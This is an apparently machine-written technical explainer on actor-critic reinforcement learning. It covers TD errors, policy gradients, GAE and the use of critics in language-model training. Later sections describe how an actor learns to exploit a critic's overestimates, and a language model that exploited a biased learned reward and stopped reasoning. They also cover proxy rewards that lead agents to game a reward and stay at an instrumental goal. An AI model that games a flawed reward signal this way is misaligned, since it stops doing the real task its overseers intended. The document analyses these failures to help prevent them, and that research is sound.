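# Actor-critic reinforcement learning and the manipulation of learned value estimates

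## What do the actor and the critic each learn?

Actor-critic methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success, called reward. They split the learning between a critic and an actor. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The actor learns to choose actions, and it uses the critic's predictions to judge the ones it has tried. Because these predictions can be wrong, the actor can sometimes increase its predicted reward by reaching situations that the critic overestimates, without collecting any more actual reward. When this happens, and what prevents it, depends on what each component learns and from what data.

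### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning models an agent's interaction with its environment as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and a new state s′. The probability of each s′ depends only on s and a, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. In an actor-critic system, the actor is the policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

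A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, because many consequences come later. A chess player who sacrifices a queen loses material now and may win the game ten moves on. Researchers therefore score behaviour by the return, the discounted sum of the rewards actually received from a given moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts about 35% as much as it would without the delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

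A return belongs to one particular run, luck included. A value is the return that a policy earns on average:

V(s) = the expected return from state s, following π

Q(s,a) = the expected return from state s after taking action a, and following π from then on

Both values depend on the policy. The same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one, and the true values change as the actor improves.

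A reward is the immediate signal the environment gives the agent, while a value is the total future reward the agent can expect, which it has to estimate from experience. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. It adds that agents nevertheless choose actions by their estimated value, because the action with the highest immediate reward is often not the one that leads to the most reward overall.

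Some value estimates are too large to be correct. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, note that if no reward exceeds U in size, no value can exceed U/(1−γ). With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. This limit applies only to true values, so a neural network that estimates them can output 50 unless its designers build the limit in.

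### How the critic learns

The most direct way to learn V(s) is to wait for the end of the episode, compute the return, and move the estimate for s some way towards it. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, points out that with an endless stream of rewards this method would need unlimited memory and would never reach its first update. The alternative rests on a small piece of algebra. Everything in the return after the first reward is itself a return, one step later and discounted once:

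Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(rₜ₊₂ + γrₜ₊₃ + …) = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides gives a condition that true values must satisfy:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Less obviously, the converse holds as well: as Barto notes, predictions that satisfy the condition at every step are correct. The critic can therefore check its predictions against each other without waiting for the end. Write V̂(s) for its value estimate, the current prediction of V(s). The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the amount by which two successive estimates and the reward between them miss the condition:

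δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had predicted, and a negative δ that it went worse. The critic then corrects the earlier estimate by a fraction η of the error, the step size:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + ηδ

If the critic is a neural network, the same δ scales the weight change that raises or lowers V̂(s). With or without a neural network, the update treats r + γV̂(s′) as a fixed target and adjusts only V̂(s) towards it.

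Part of that target is a later value estimate, which stands in for the rewards still to come. This is called bootstrapping. Barto argues that it isn't circular because the target also contains one real reward that the old estimate lacked, so learning resembles "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The estimates converge to the true values under fairly general conditions: situations must recur, the critic's input must be rich enough to distinguish states with different futures, and the policy must stay fixed while the critic learns. An actor-critic system violates the last condition by design, since the actor keeps changing.

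A corridor of two cells illustrates the procedure. The agent starts in the first cell and can only move forward. It earns no reward for stepping into the second cell and a reward of 1 for stepping out of the far end. In this example, γ is 0.9, η is 0.5, and both value estimates start at 0. The true values are 0.9 for the first cell and 1 for the second.

In the first episode, leaving the first cell gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. Leaving the second gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because no reward follows the end of the corridor, and the second cell's estimate rises to 0.5. In the next episode, leaving the first cell gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises its estimate to 0.225. Leaving the second gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises its estimate to 0.75.

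| Episode | δ on leaving the first cell | Estimate, first cell | δ on leaving the second cell | Estimate, second cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| True value | | 0.9 | | 1 |

After ten episodes the estimates are 0.890 for the first cell and 0.999 for the second. The effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell per episode. The first cell's estimate rises in the second episode, although the step out of that cell has never produced a reward. The whole rise comes from the critic's estimate for the second cell, which in this example was approaching the correct value.

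### How the actor learns

The actor has parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, which determine π(a|s). Let J(θ) be the value of the starting state under that policy. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. In the form that Kumar and colleagues use, it reads

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)]

The average E runs over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. Under the theorem, the agent makes each action more likely in proportion to its value. This is convenient because the agent need not work out how a change in policy would alter the states it later visits, even though the change does alter them.

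Taken literally the rule is noisy. If every action in a state has a value near 100, each one receives a large push upwards whenever the agent tries it, and the small differences that matter get lost. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline b(s), a quantity that may depend on the state but not on the action. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and a constant has no gradient:

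Σₐ b(s)∇π(a|s) = b(s)∇1 = 0

V(s) is a natural choice of baseline. What remains is Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of an action over what the policy achieves from that state on average. The TD error is an estimate of exactly this quantity from a single step: if the critic were perfect, the average δ after taking a in s would equal Q(s,a) − V(s). The simplest actor-critic algorithm therefore reuses the critic's error signal, with a step size α for the actor:

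θ ← θ + αδ∇log π(a|s)

(Strictly, the discounted theorem also shrinks the update at step t by γᵗ, a factor that many implementations leave out.)

Suppose the agent in the corridor gains a second option in the first cell, quitting, which ends the episode with no reward. It has gone forward in both episodes so far, and the actor still gives each option a probability of one half. In the third episode it goes forward again and δ is 0.45. With a standard softmax policy (one adjustable preference per action, turned into probabilities) and α = 0.5, the probability of going forward rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. The actor learns this before the agent receives any reward in that episode.

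The theorem does not require a critic. An agent could play each episode to the end and use the return itself in place of Q(s,a), as an algorithm called REINFORCE does. But returns are noisy and arrive late. The return that follows an early move in a long game depends on chance at every later step and on the quality of every later choice, and the early move may have contributed very little to it. Averaging can remove the noise, but, as Kumar and colleagues observe, it takes an inordinate number of trials. A target made of one reward and one value estimate is affected by chance in only one step, and it is available immediately. According to Barto, the critic's signal allows an actor that learns only from immediate feedback to improve the long-term sum of rewards.

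Replacing the return with a critic's estimate introduces bias, because the estimate may be wrong in the same direction every time, whereas the return is correct on average even if any single one is far off. Kumar and colleagues treat the actor's updates as steps in a biased direction, with a bias that shrinks as the critic performs more updates for each step of the actor. They identify the critic's error as the main bottleneck on how fast the whole system learns. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto use the same distinction to define actor-critic methods. In a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, they exclude methods that learn a value function but use it only as a baseline. They argue that only bootstrapping makes the result depend in the long run on the quality of the value estimates.

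### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has had access to its exact state. In practice it often has only an observation, such as a camera image or a sensor reading, which may fit several states. If the two cells of the corridor look alike, the current observation is not enough to determine whether the exit is one step away or two. An agent with memory can do better by taking into account that it has already moved forward once.

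A belief state is an agent's internal summary of its past observations and actions, from which it predicts what comes next. When the agent knows the rules of its environment exactly, the belief state can be a list of probabilities b(s), one for each possible state. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has probably led, and the first factor re-weights that prediction by how well each candidate state explains the observation. Large systems rarely have the exact rules, so they use a neural network that compresses the history into a vector of numbers. This network is often trained to forecast the next observation. The agent's predictive model is the component that produces belief states and makes such forecasts. The actor and the critic then take the belief state as input in place of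 s.

Sutton and Barto mostly set this problem aside by assuming that a preprocessing system, nominally part of the environment, delivers the state signal. With a learned belief state, that processing happens inside the agent and can be wrong like any other learned component. If the agent in the corridor where forward is the only move assigns a probability of 0.8 to being in the second cell and 0.2 to being in the first, a critic that has learned both cells' values perfectly will estimate the value as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If the agent is actually in the first cell, this estimate is 0.08 too high, even though the critic's value for each cell is correct.

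### Origins of the architecture

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) introduced the architecture in a paper on balancing a pole hinged to a movable cart. The only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track, often well after the push that had caused the failure. One neuron-like element learned which way to push. A second, the "adaptive critic element", learned to turn the rare failure signal into an evaluation at every moment. Sutton and Barto trace these ideas to earlier work. The task came from Michie and Chambers, whose program BOXES had tackled it in 1968. The word "critic" came from a 1973 paper by Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, who distinguished learning with a critic from learning with a teacher and applied the idea to blackjack. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had adjusted earlier evaluations towards later ones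 in 1959, and Ian Witten had published what appears to be the first explicit TD learning rule in 1977. Barto and Sutton's group discovered Witten's paper only in 1981, as it was finishing its own work.

Animal psychology supplied much of the inspiration. Pavlov's assistant trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome that announced food, then repeatedly showed it a black square followed by the metronome and no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. A predictor of reward had come to work as a reward, and Sutton and Barto describe the critic's estimates as doing the same for the actor. They also note that such learned reinforcers lose their effect when food no longer follows. In a task where reward comes only at the end, the TD error first appears at the reward, moves to earlier and earlier predictors with practice, and finally disappears at the reward. Wolfram Schultz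 had recorded a similar shift in the dopamine neurons of monkeys reaching for food, and Barto hypothesised that these neurons carry the TD error to both an actor and a critic. The mathematics of the combined system took longer to develop. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms that run on two time scales, with a critic that learns quickly and an actor that changes slowly enough for the critic to keep up. They also showed that a linear critic should have input features matched to the actor's parameters, since the actor's gradient depends only on certain components of Q. Their later paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proves two convergence results.

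### One error signal, two aims

In the network that Barto sketches, the critic's unit and the actor's units receive the same signal, δ, and their learning rules are almost identical, but the rules have different effects. The critic's update moves V̂(s) so that δ will be nearer to zero the next time, whether the estimate was too high or too low, so training pushes the critic towards accuracy. The actor's update makes actions with a positive δ more likely and actions with a negative δ less likely, so it pushes the actor towards whatever scores well rather than towards a δ of zero.

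The score includes V̂(s′), and the actor's rule treats a high estimate the same way whether or not later rewards will bear it out. Suppose the first cell of the corridor is correctly estimated at 0.9, but the second is wrongly estimated at 3. A step forward then produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 = 1.8. With correct estimates, δ would be zero. The step brings no reward in either case.

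## In what sense does the critic reward the actor?

In the corridor, the false estimate of 3 raised the actor's score because the actor learned from the TD error, which includes the critic's estimate for the next state. Other actor-critic algorithms use the critic differently, and in some of them the same mistake gives the actor no incentive. The critic's estimate can serve as a baseline for observed returns, a substitute for rewards not yet received, the quantity the actor directly maximises, or the final value of an imagined sequence of steps.

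Suppose an agent can go left or right. Neither step brings an immediate reward, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Going left leads to a state with a true value of 2, which the critic overestimates at 5. Going right leads to a state with a true value of 3, which the critic estimates correctly. The agent would therefore do better to go right. The actor currently chooses each direction half the time, so the critic's estimate for the starting state is 4, the average of 5 and 3, although the true value is 2.5.

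### A baseline for observed returns

In the most cautious use of the critic, the agent finishes the episode and the actor learns from the difference between the return and the estimate:

θ ← θ + α(Gₜ − V̂(sₜ))∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Going left scores 2 − 4 = −2 and going right scores 3 − 4 = −1. Both scores are negative, so each update makes the action just taken less likely, but the effect is twice as strong for left. On average the actor shifts towards right, the better action.

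This calculation uses the 4 but not the false 5. The 4 is also wrong, but this causes no lasting harm, because the critic's error in a state, e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s), is the same whichever action the actor takes there. Like any baseline, the error drops out of the average update, however large it is, so the actor gains nothing from it.

The error does add noise. Suppose the actor has a single parameter, its preference for left over right. When both actions are equally likely, ∇log π is ½ for left and −½ for right. The updates, before multiplying by the step size, are as follows. A negative update makes the actor more likely to choose right.

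| Estimate for the starting state | Update after going left | Update after going right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (correct) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −49 | +48.5 | −0.25 |

Every episode moves the actor in the right direction when the baseline is correct, but a baseline of 100 makes the actor swing back and forth, so the useful signal appears only over a great many episodes.

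The cancellation requires a baseline that does not depend on the action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, use this to give the critic information the actor lacks, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. The critic must not receive the later moves or the final reward of the same attempt, because the action may have influenced them.

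### A substitute for later rewards

A bootstrapping algorithm updates the actor without waiting for the return, using the TD error, r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), in place of Gₜ − V̂(sₜ), as in the corridor.

Left now scores 0 + 5 − 4 = +1 and right scores 0 + 3 − 4 = −1, so their order has reversed. The average update is +0.5, towards left. As these updates change the actor, the expected return falls from 2.5 towards 2, while the average estimate for the states the agent reaches rises from 4 towards 5.

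The error in V̂(s) still cancels, but the error in V̂(s′) does not, because the action influences which s′ comes next, so e(s′) can differ between actions. The critic rewards the actor in the sense that, while this error lasts, γe(s′) affects the actor's update exactly as a reward of that size would. For example, if the critic had estimated the left state correctly at 2 and the step had earned a real reward of 3, the score would also have been 3 + 2 − 4 = +1.

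### The critic's output as the objective

Deterministic policy gradient (DPG), its neural-network version DDPG, and soft actor-critic go further and make the critic's estimate the thing that the actor maximises. Researchers use these algorithms mainly for continuous actions, such as the force that a robot applies at a joint. The critic estimates Q(s,a), the actor outputs an action π(s), and the actor's parameters move in whichever direction raises the estimate:

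∇Q̂(s,π(s)) = ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ̂(s,a), evaluated at a = π(s)

The first factor is how the action changes with the actor's parameters. The second is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. Soft actor-critic keeps the policy random and adds a bonus for randomness, but its actor also follows this slope.

Suppose the agent can steer anywhere from a = −1 (left) to a = +1 (right). The true value is 2.5 + 0.5a, which rises towards the right, but the critic's estimate is 4 − a, which rises towards the left. The actor therefore steers further left until it reaches a = −1, where the estimate is 5 and the true value is 2. It can do this without collecting any new rewards, because the slope comes entirely from the critic, even at actions the agent has never tried. Adding a uniform error of 100 to the critic's estimate would do no further harm, because 104 − a has the same slope.

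*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact difference between the actor's objective and the true expected return. Up to a scaling factor, the return equals the objective plus the critic's TD errors on the states and actions the policy visits. At the far left of the example, the objective is 5, the TD errors that follow add up to −3, and the return is 2. The correction changes with the policy, but the usual actor update leaves it out. Wen and colleagues estimated the missing term and added it to soft actor-critic, and reported better sample efficiency and final performance in small tabular problems and continuous control.

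### The end of an imagined rollout

Agents in the Dreamer family learn a predictive model of their environment, usually called a world model, and train the actor inside it. Starting from a belief state, the model generates a rollout, a sequence of H predicted steps with predicted rewards, and the critic supplies the value of the last predicted state ẑ:

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴV̂(ẑ_H)

In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) describe how these algorithms send the gradient of the outcome back through the world model to the policy. They point out that this requires continuous actions, since a discrete choice such as "yes" can't be changed by a small amount. For discrete actions, an algorithm can instead score the imagined steps and apply the ∇log π rule.

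With a one-step rollout, left scores 5 and right scores 3, so the critic's error has the same effect as in ordinary bootstrapping. A longer rollout that reached the actual reward would rank the two actions correctly, but only if the model predicted that reward accurately. Longer rollouts make the actor depend less on the critic and more on the model, whose errors it can also exploit.

| Use of the estimate | What drives the actor | Effect of the false 5 |
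|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Observed return minus V̂(s) | None |
| Substitute for later rewards | r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) | Same as an extra reward of 3 for going left |
| Objective | Slope of Q̂(s,a) | The slope points left, so the actor keeps moving left |
| End of imagined rollout | Predicted rewards plus γᴴV̂(ẑ_H) | Same as an extra reward of 3 if the rollout stops at the left state |

### Multi-step returns and λ

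An algorithm can also settle between the baseline and the one-step TD error by counting k real rewards before it turns to the critic:

Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

At k = 1 this is the TD error. When k reaches the end of the episode, the tail disappears and only the baseline use remains. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, avoids choosing one k by averaging over all of them, with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. Each Â⁽ᵏ⁾ is itself a discounted sum of k TD errors, because the estimates in between cancel in pairs. The average therefore has a simple form:

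Â = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step TD error, and setting λ = 1 gives the full return minus V̂(sₜ), an estimate that is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the critic is.

Suppose the left state gives its reward of 2 on the next step and the episode then ends. Going left produces a TD error of +1, followed by 2 − 5 = −3, so it scores 1 − 3λ. Going right produces −1, followed by 3 − 3 = 0, so it scores −1. Left scores higher whenever λ is below ⅔. At λ = 0.95, left scores −1.85, so right correctly scores higher. But if the reward arrives after n steps and the critic's estimate stays at 5 until then, left scores 1 − 3λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, left wrongly scores higher again once n reaches 8.

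Schulman and colleagues offer an interpretation that explains this. The TD error is the real reward plus a bonus, γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), for reaching a state with a higher estimate. If the actor adds up these bonuses over a whole episode with the ordinary discount γ, each later estimate is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the baseline −V̂(sₜ). With the steeper discount γλ, the later subtraction counts for less than the earlier addition, so the actor keeps part of the bonus for visiting an overestimated state even after that state's estimate is subtracted.

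A λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate. But Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more data cannot remove it and it can lead learning to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

### Critics in language-model training

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. Early systems trained on human feedback mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO scored tokens with GAE, and its critic was typically a copy of the language model modified to output a single number.

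*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative without a critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that project, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 16 of the 64 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, every token of a correct answer receives about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which violates the condition on baselines, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that, before the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the update by a constant factor (63/64 for a group of 64).

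*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. The reward also arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists systems from Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax trained without a critic.

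GRPO has no value estimate for the actor to exploit, although a learned reward model, if there is one, can still be wrong. However, all the tokens in an answer share one score, so if a solution is correct for nine steps and fails at the tenth, GRPO makes all ten less likely.

Later research has supported some complaints about critics. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from a partial solution. The larger critics were not much more accurate, and results varied sharply with the random seed. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies another weakness, "value flattening", in which PPO critics can distinguish between responses but miss changes in value within a response. If the estimate is completely flat, the TD error is zero at every token except the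 last, so the critic does not help identify which step went wrong.

### Why some developers have brought the critic back

GRPO needs several attempts at each task, and training has to wait for the slowest. This delay matters much more for agents that spend hours writing and testing code than for short maths answers. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore returned to a critic and one attempt per task. They pretrained the critic on a large body of data, updated it twice for every update of the actor, and froze its attention layers to keep training stable. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their model solved 29.8% of the tasks, compared with 27.0% for a version trained with GRPO and the same stabilising technique. They report that the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion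 parameters, used the method in training.

The result seems to depend on the quality of the critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without the pretrained critic, which is not public. This version beat GRPO on agentic tasks but lost to it on reasoning tasks, and it lagged well behind early in training, while the critic was still poor.

Whether restoring the critic also restores the incentive to exploit it depends on λ. At λ = 0.95, the score of a token 1,000 steps from the end would depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Hou and colleagues instead set λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), so that it rises with the length of the response. In a long response, this gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's score. In the left-right example, an overestimate that lasted until the final token would still reverse the order, because 1 − 3 × 0.51 is −0.53, which is higher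 than −1.

Venkatraman and colleagues advise against λ below 1 for language models and use the critic only as a baseline. Giving the critic extra information, such as a reference answer or the other attempts at the same task, produced the highest training rewards in all four of their comparisons, with the largest gain on Sudoku. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that a smaller λ makes the actor's score more sensitive to critic error. Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking, where a model scores well through flaws in the reward signal, because a baseline leaves the objective unchanged on average. This argument holds at λ = 1, but below 1 it requires an accurate critic.

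The most systematic comparison comes from Wei and colleagues, who carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two quantities. The alignment c measures how closely its average update points in the direction of the true policy gradient, and ν measures its noise. For a batch of B attempts, the expected alignment of a single update is roughly

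c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise but cannot raise the result above c. In the left-right example, one-step bootstrapping has c = −1, so more data would only make the actor move the wrong way more consistently.

The training runs fit this account. On maths problems, the best PPO version beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 attempts. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on bootstrapping, while PPO with less bootstrapping stayed level with GRPO. On computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes and tied with GRPO at 2,048. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, and Wei and colleagues measured c and ν directly only in simulated control tasks. In practice, the critic saved compute, with one PPO run matching GRPO in 91 GPU-hours instead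 of 342.

Even an algorithm with λ = 1 needs a substitute for later rewards when a crash cuts an episode short. The usual advice is to use the critic's estimate. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that, in experiments on phone-operating agents, assuming a future value of zero instead led to faster learning and higher final success rates. Zero is often too low, but it is an estimate the actor cannot inflate.

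### A critic as the only reward

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the critic literally rewards the actor. They trained a critic to predict whether a maths solution would be correct, froze it, and used its estimate at the last token as the only reward. The same network supplied the baseline at earlier tokens, with λ = 1. Errors at the earlier tokens therefore cancelled on average, while errors at the last token were included in the actor's reward.

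The critic was good at its original job, but among equally successful answers to the same problem, it gave longer ones lower scores. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning. When they corrected the score for length, performance first rose above that of ordinary PPO, then fell back as the model exploited the remaining bias. Training succeeded when they corrected for length and then reduced the score to pass or fail, so that pushing it further above the threshold added no reward. This rule agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of a sample of 512 solutions. Training on it matched PPO with real rewards, though the critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked solutions.

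## What happens if value is added up as though it were reward?

Li and colleagues trained a language model on a critic's estimate alone. They used the estimate once per solution, and their difficulties came from errors in it. When an actor instead receives a value estimate as a reward at every step, even a perfectly accurate estimate can lead it to learn the wrong behavior.

Suppose the agent in the two-cell corridor can also wait in a cell, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to walk straight out, and the values under that policy are still 0.9 for the first cell and 1 for the second. Now suppose a designer who wants to speed up learning adds the value of the current cell to the reward at every step. Leaving the second cell then earns 2 (the real reward plus the value) and ends the episode, whereas waiting there forever earns 1 per step, a discounted total of 1/(1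 − 0.9) = 10.

An actor trained on this total learns to wait and never collect the reward, because each step of waiting adds the critic's value estimate to the total again. This happens even though the estimate is correct, since a value of 1 predicts one reward at the exit.

### Why TD errors are safe to add

TD errors contain the same values, yet over a complete episode they add up to something harmless. For an episode of T steps, the discounted sum is

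δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹δ_T₋₁ = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T) + γᵀV̂(s_T) − V̂(s₀)

The sum of TD errors telescopes because the estimates between the first and the last cancel, like the bonuses that Schulman and colleagues describe. If the episode has really ended, V̂(s_T) is zero and the sum is the return minus V̂(s₀). The actor cannot change V̂(s₀), the estimate for its starting state, so maximising the sum means maximising the return, however inaccurate the critic is.

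In the corridor, waiting in the second cell now produces 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 per step, or a discounted total of −1 if the agent waits forever. Leaving produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Leaving is therefore better by 1, which equals the real reward for leaving.

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this cancellation into a general method in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses any function of the state, the potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. This changes the action values in a simple way:

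Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, as a baseline does, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. A potential that roughly tracks the true values gives the agent useful feedback long before the first real reward, while a poor one can slow learning. If the designer uses the critic's estimate as the potential, the shaped reward is the TD error.

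### When an episode stops early

After the cancellation, only the first estimate and the last one, γᵀV̂(s_T), remain. The last estimate is zero if the episode reaches a terminal state, and its discounted value shrinks towards zero if the episode continues forever. But if a time limit stops the episode and the training system uses the last estimate in place of the missing rewards, that term stays in the total.

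If the corridor has a limit of two steps, an agent that walks straight out earns a return of 0.9, and its TD errors add up to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An agent that steps into the second cell and waits earns nothing, but its TD errors add up to 0.81 × 1 − 0.9 = −0.09. The returns differ by 0.9, but the totals used to train the actor differ by only 0.09, because the second total includes credit for an exit that the agent never made. With correct values, walking out still scores higher, but waiting scores higher if the critic overestimates the second cell by a little more than 11%.

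Setting the last estimate to zero, as in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, restores the full difference of 0.9, but it treats the time limit as the real end of the task.

### Treating a means as an end

Value gets into a reward function more often by accident than by design, because people reward useful intermediate steps as well as the goal. Few designers would knowingly add a critic's estimate to the reward at every step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much value must be mixed into the reward to do serious harm.

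They consider an agent that runs for ever and judge a policy by its average reward per step. Since an endless undiscounted sum of rewards may have no finite value, they use a relative value, V\*(s). This is the total amount by which the rewards from state s onwards exceed the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy. A proxy reward function r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with this value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

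c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it does not change which policies it favours. The important number is β, which measures how far the proxy conflates value with reward, and at β = 1 the proxy is pure value.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
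|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise the common state | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 but leads to the large reward M. The best policy always moves. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment.

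With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the intended cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives M/20 = 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1, and nothing else changes.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cycle | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

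An agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, although the proxy still gives the terminal goal twenty times as much. This is because the agent can spend all of its time at the instrumental goal, but no more than about 1% of its time at the terminal goal under any policy.

This proxy has a degree of conflation of about 0.10. Solving the equations for these values of M and ε gives a tipping point just above 0.06, so a reward function made of roughly 94% true reward and 6% correct value already makes the worst policy score best. Theorem 1 generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation β, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof by Marklund and colleagues works whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.10 this requires M above 900, which is much stricter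 than necessary for the worked example.

Potential-based shaping would have used the same information and avoided the problem. The instrumental goal's relative value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's because a reward of 20 is one step away. Shaping adds 18.6 when the agent moves from the common state to the instrumental goal and nothing while it stays there, and over a full cycle the additions and subtractions cancel. The conflated proxy instead gives the agent a share of the 18.6 at every step it stays.

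Discounting also matters, although the theorem leaves it out, because a short horizon limits how often the agent can collect the same anticipated reward. In the worked example, when the agent starts at the instrumental goal and γ = 0.9, the discounted proxy return is about 20 for the intended cycle and 10 for staying, so the agent moves on. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 41 for the cycle and 100 for staying, so it stays.

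Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. First, some states give a high reward but cannot be visited often. Second, other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but give rewards well below average. Many ordinary goals have the first property, because a task cannot be completed again once it is finished.

### How a reward learned from human choices comes to contain value

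Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices. In the method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learning algorithm assumes that the probability of each choice depends on the difference between the total rewards in the two clips.

People also care about where a clip is heading. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that must reach a treasure in the corner of a grid, where only the treasure's square carries a reward. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the rewards in each add up to zero, and the method predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. But people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. The algorithm can account for this preference only by assigning reward to the squares closer to the treasure, which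 have value but no reward.

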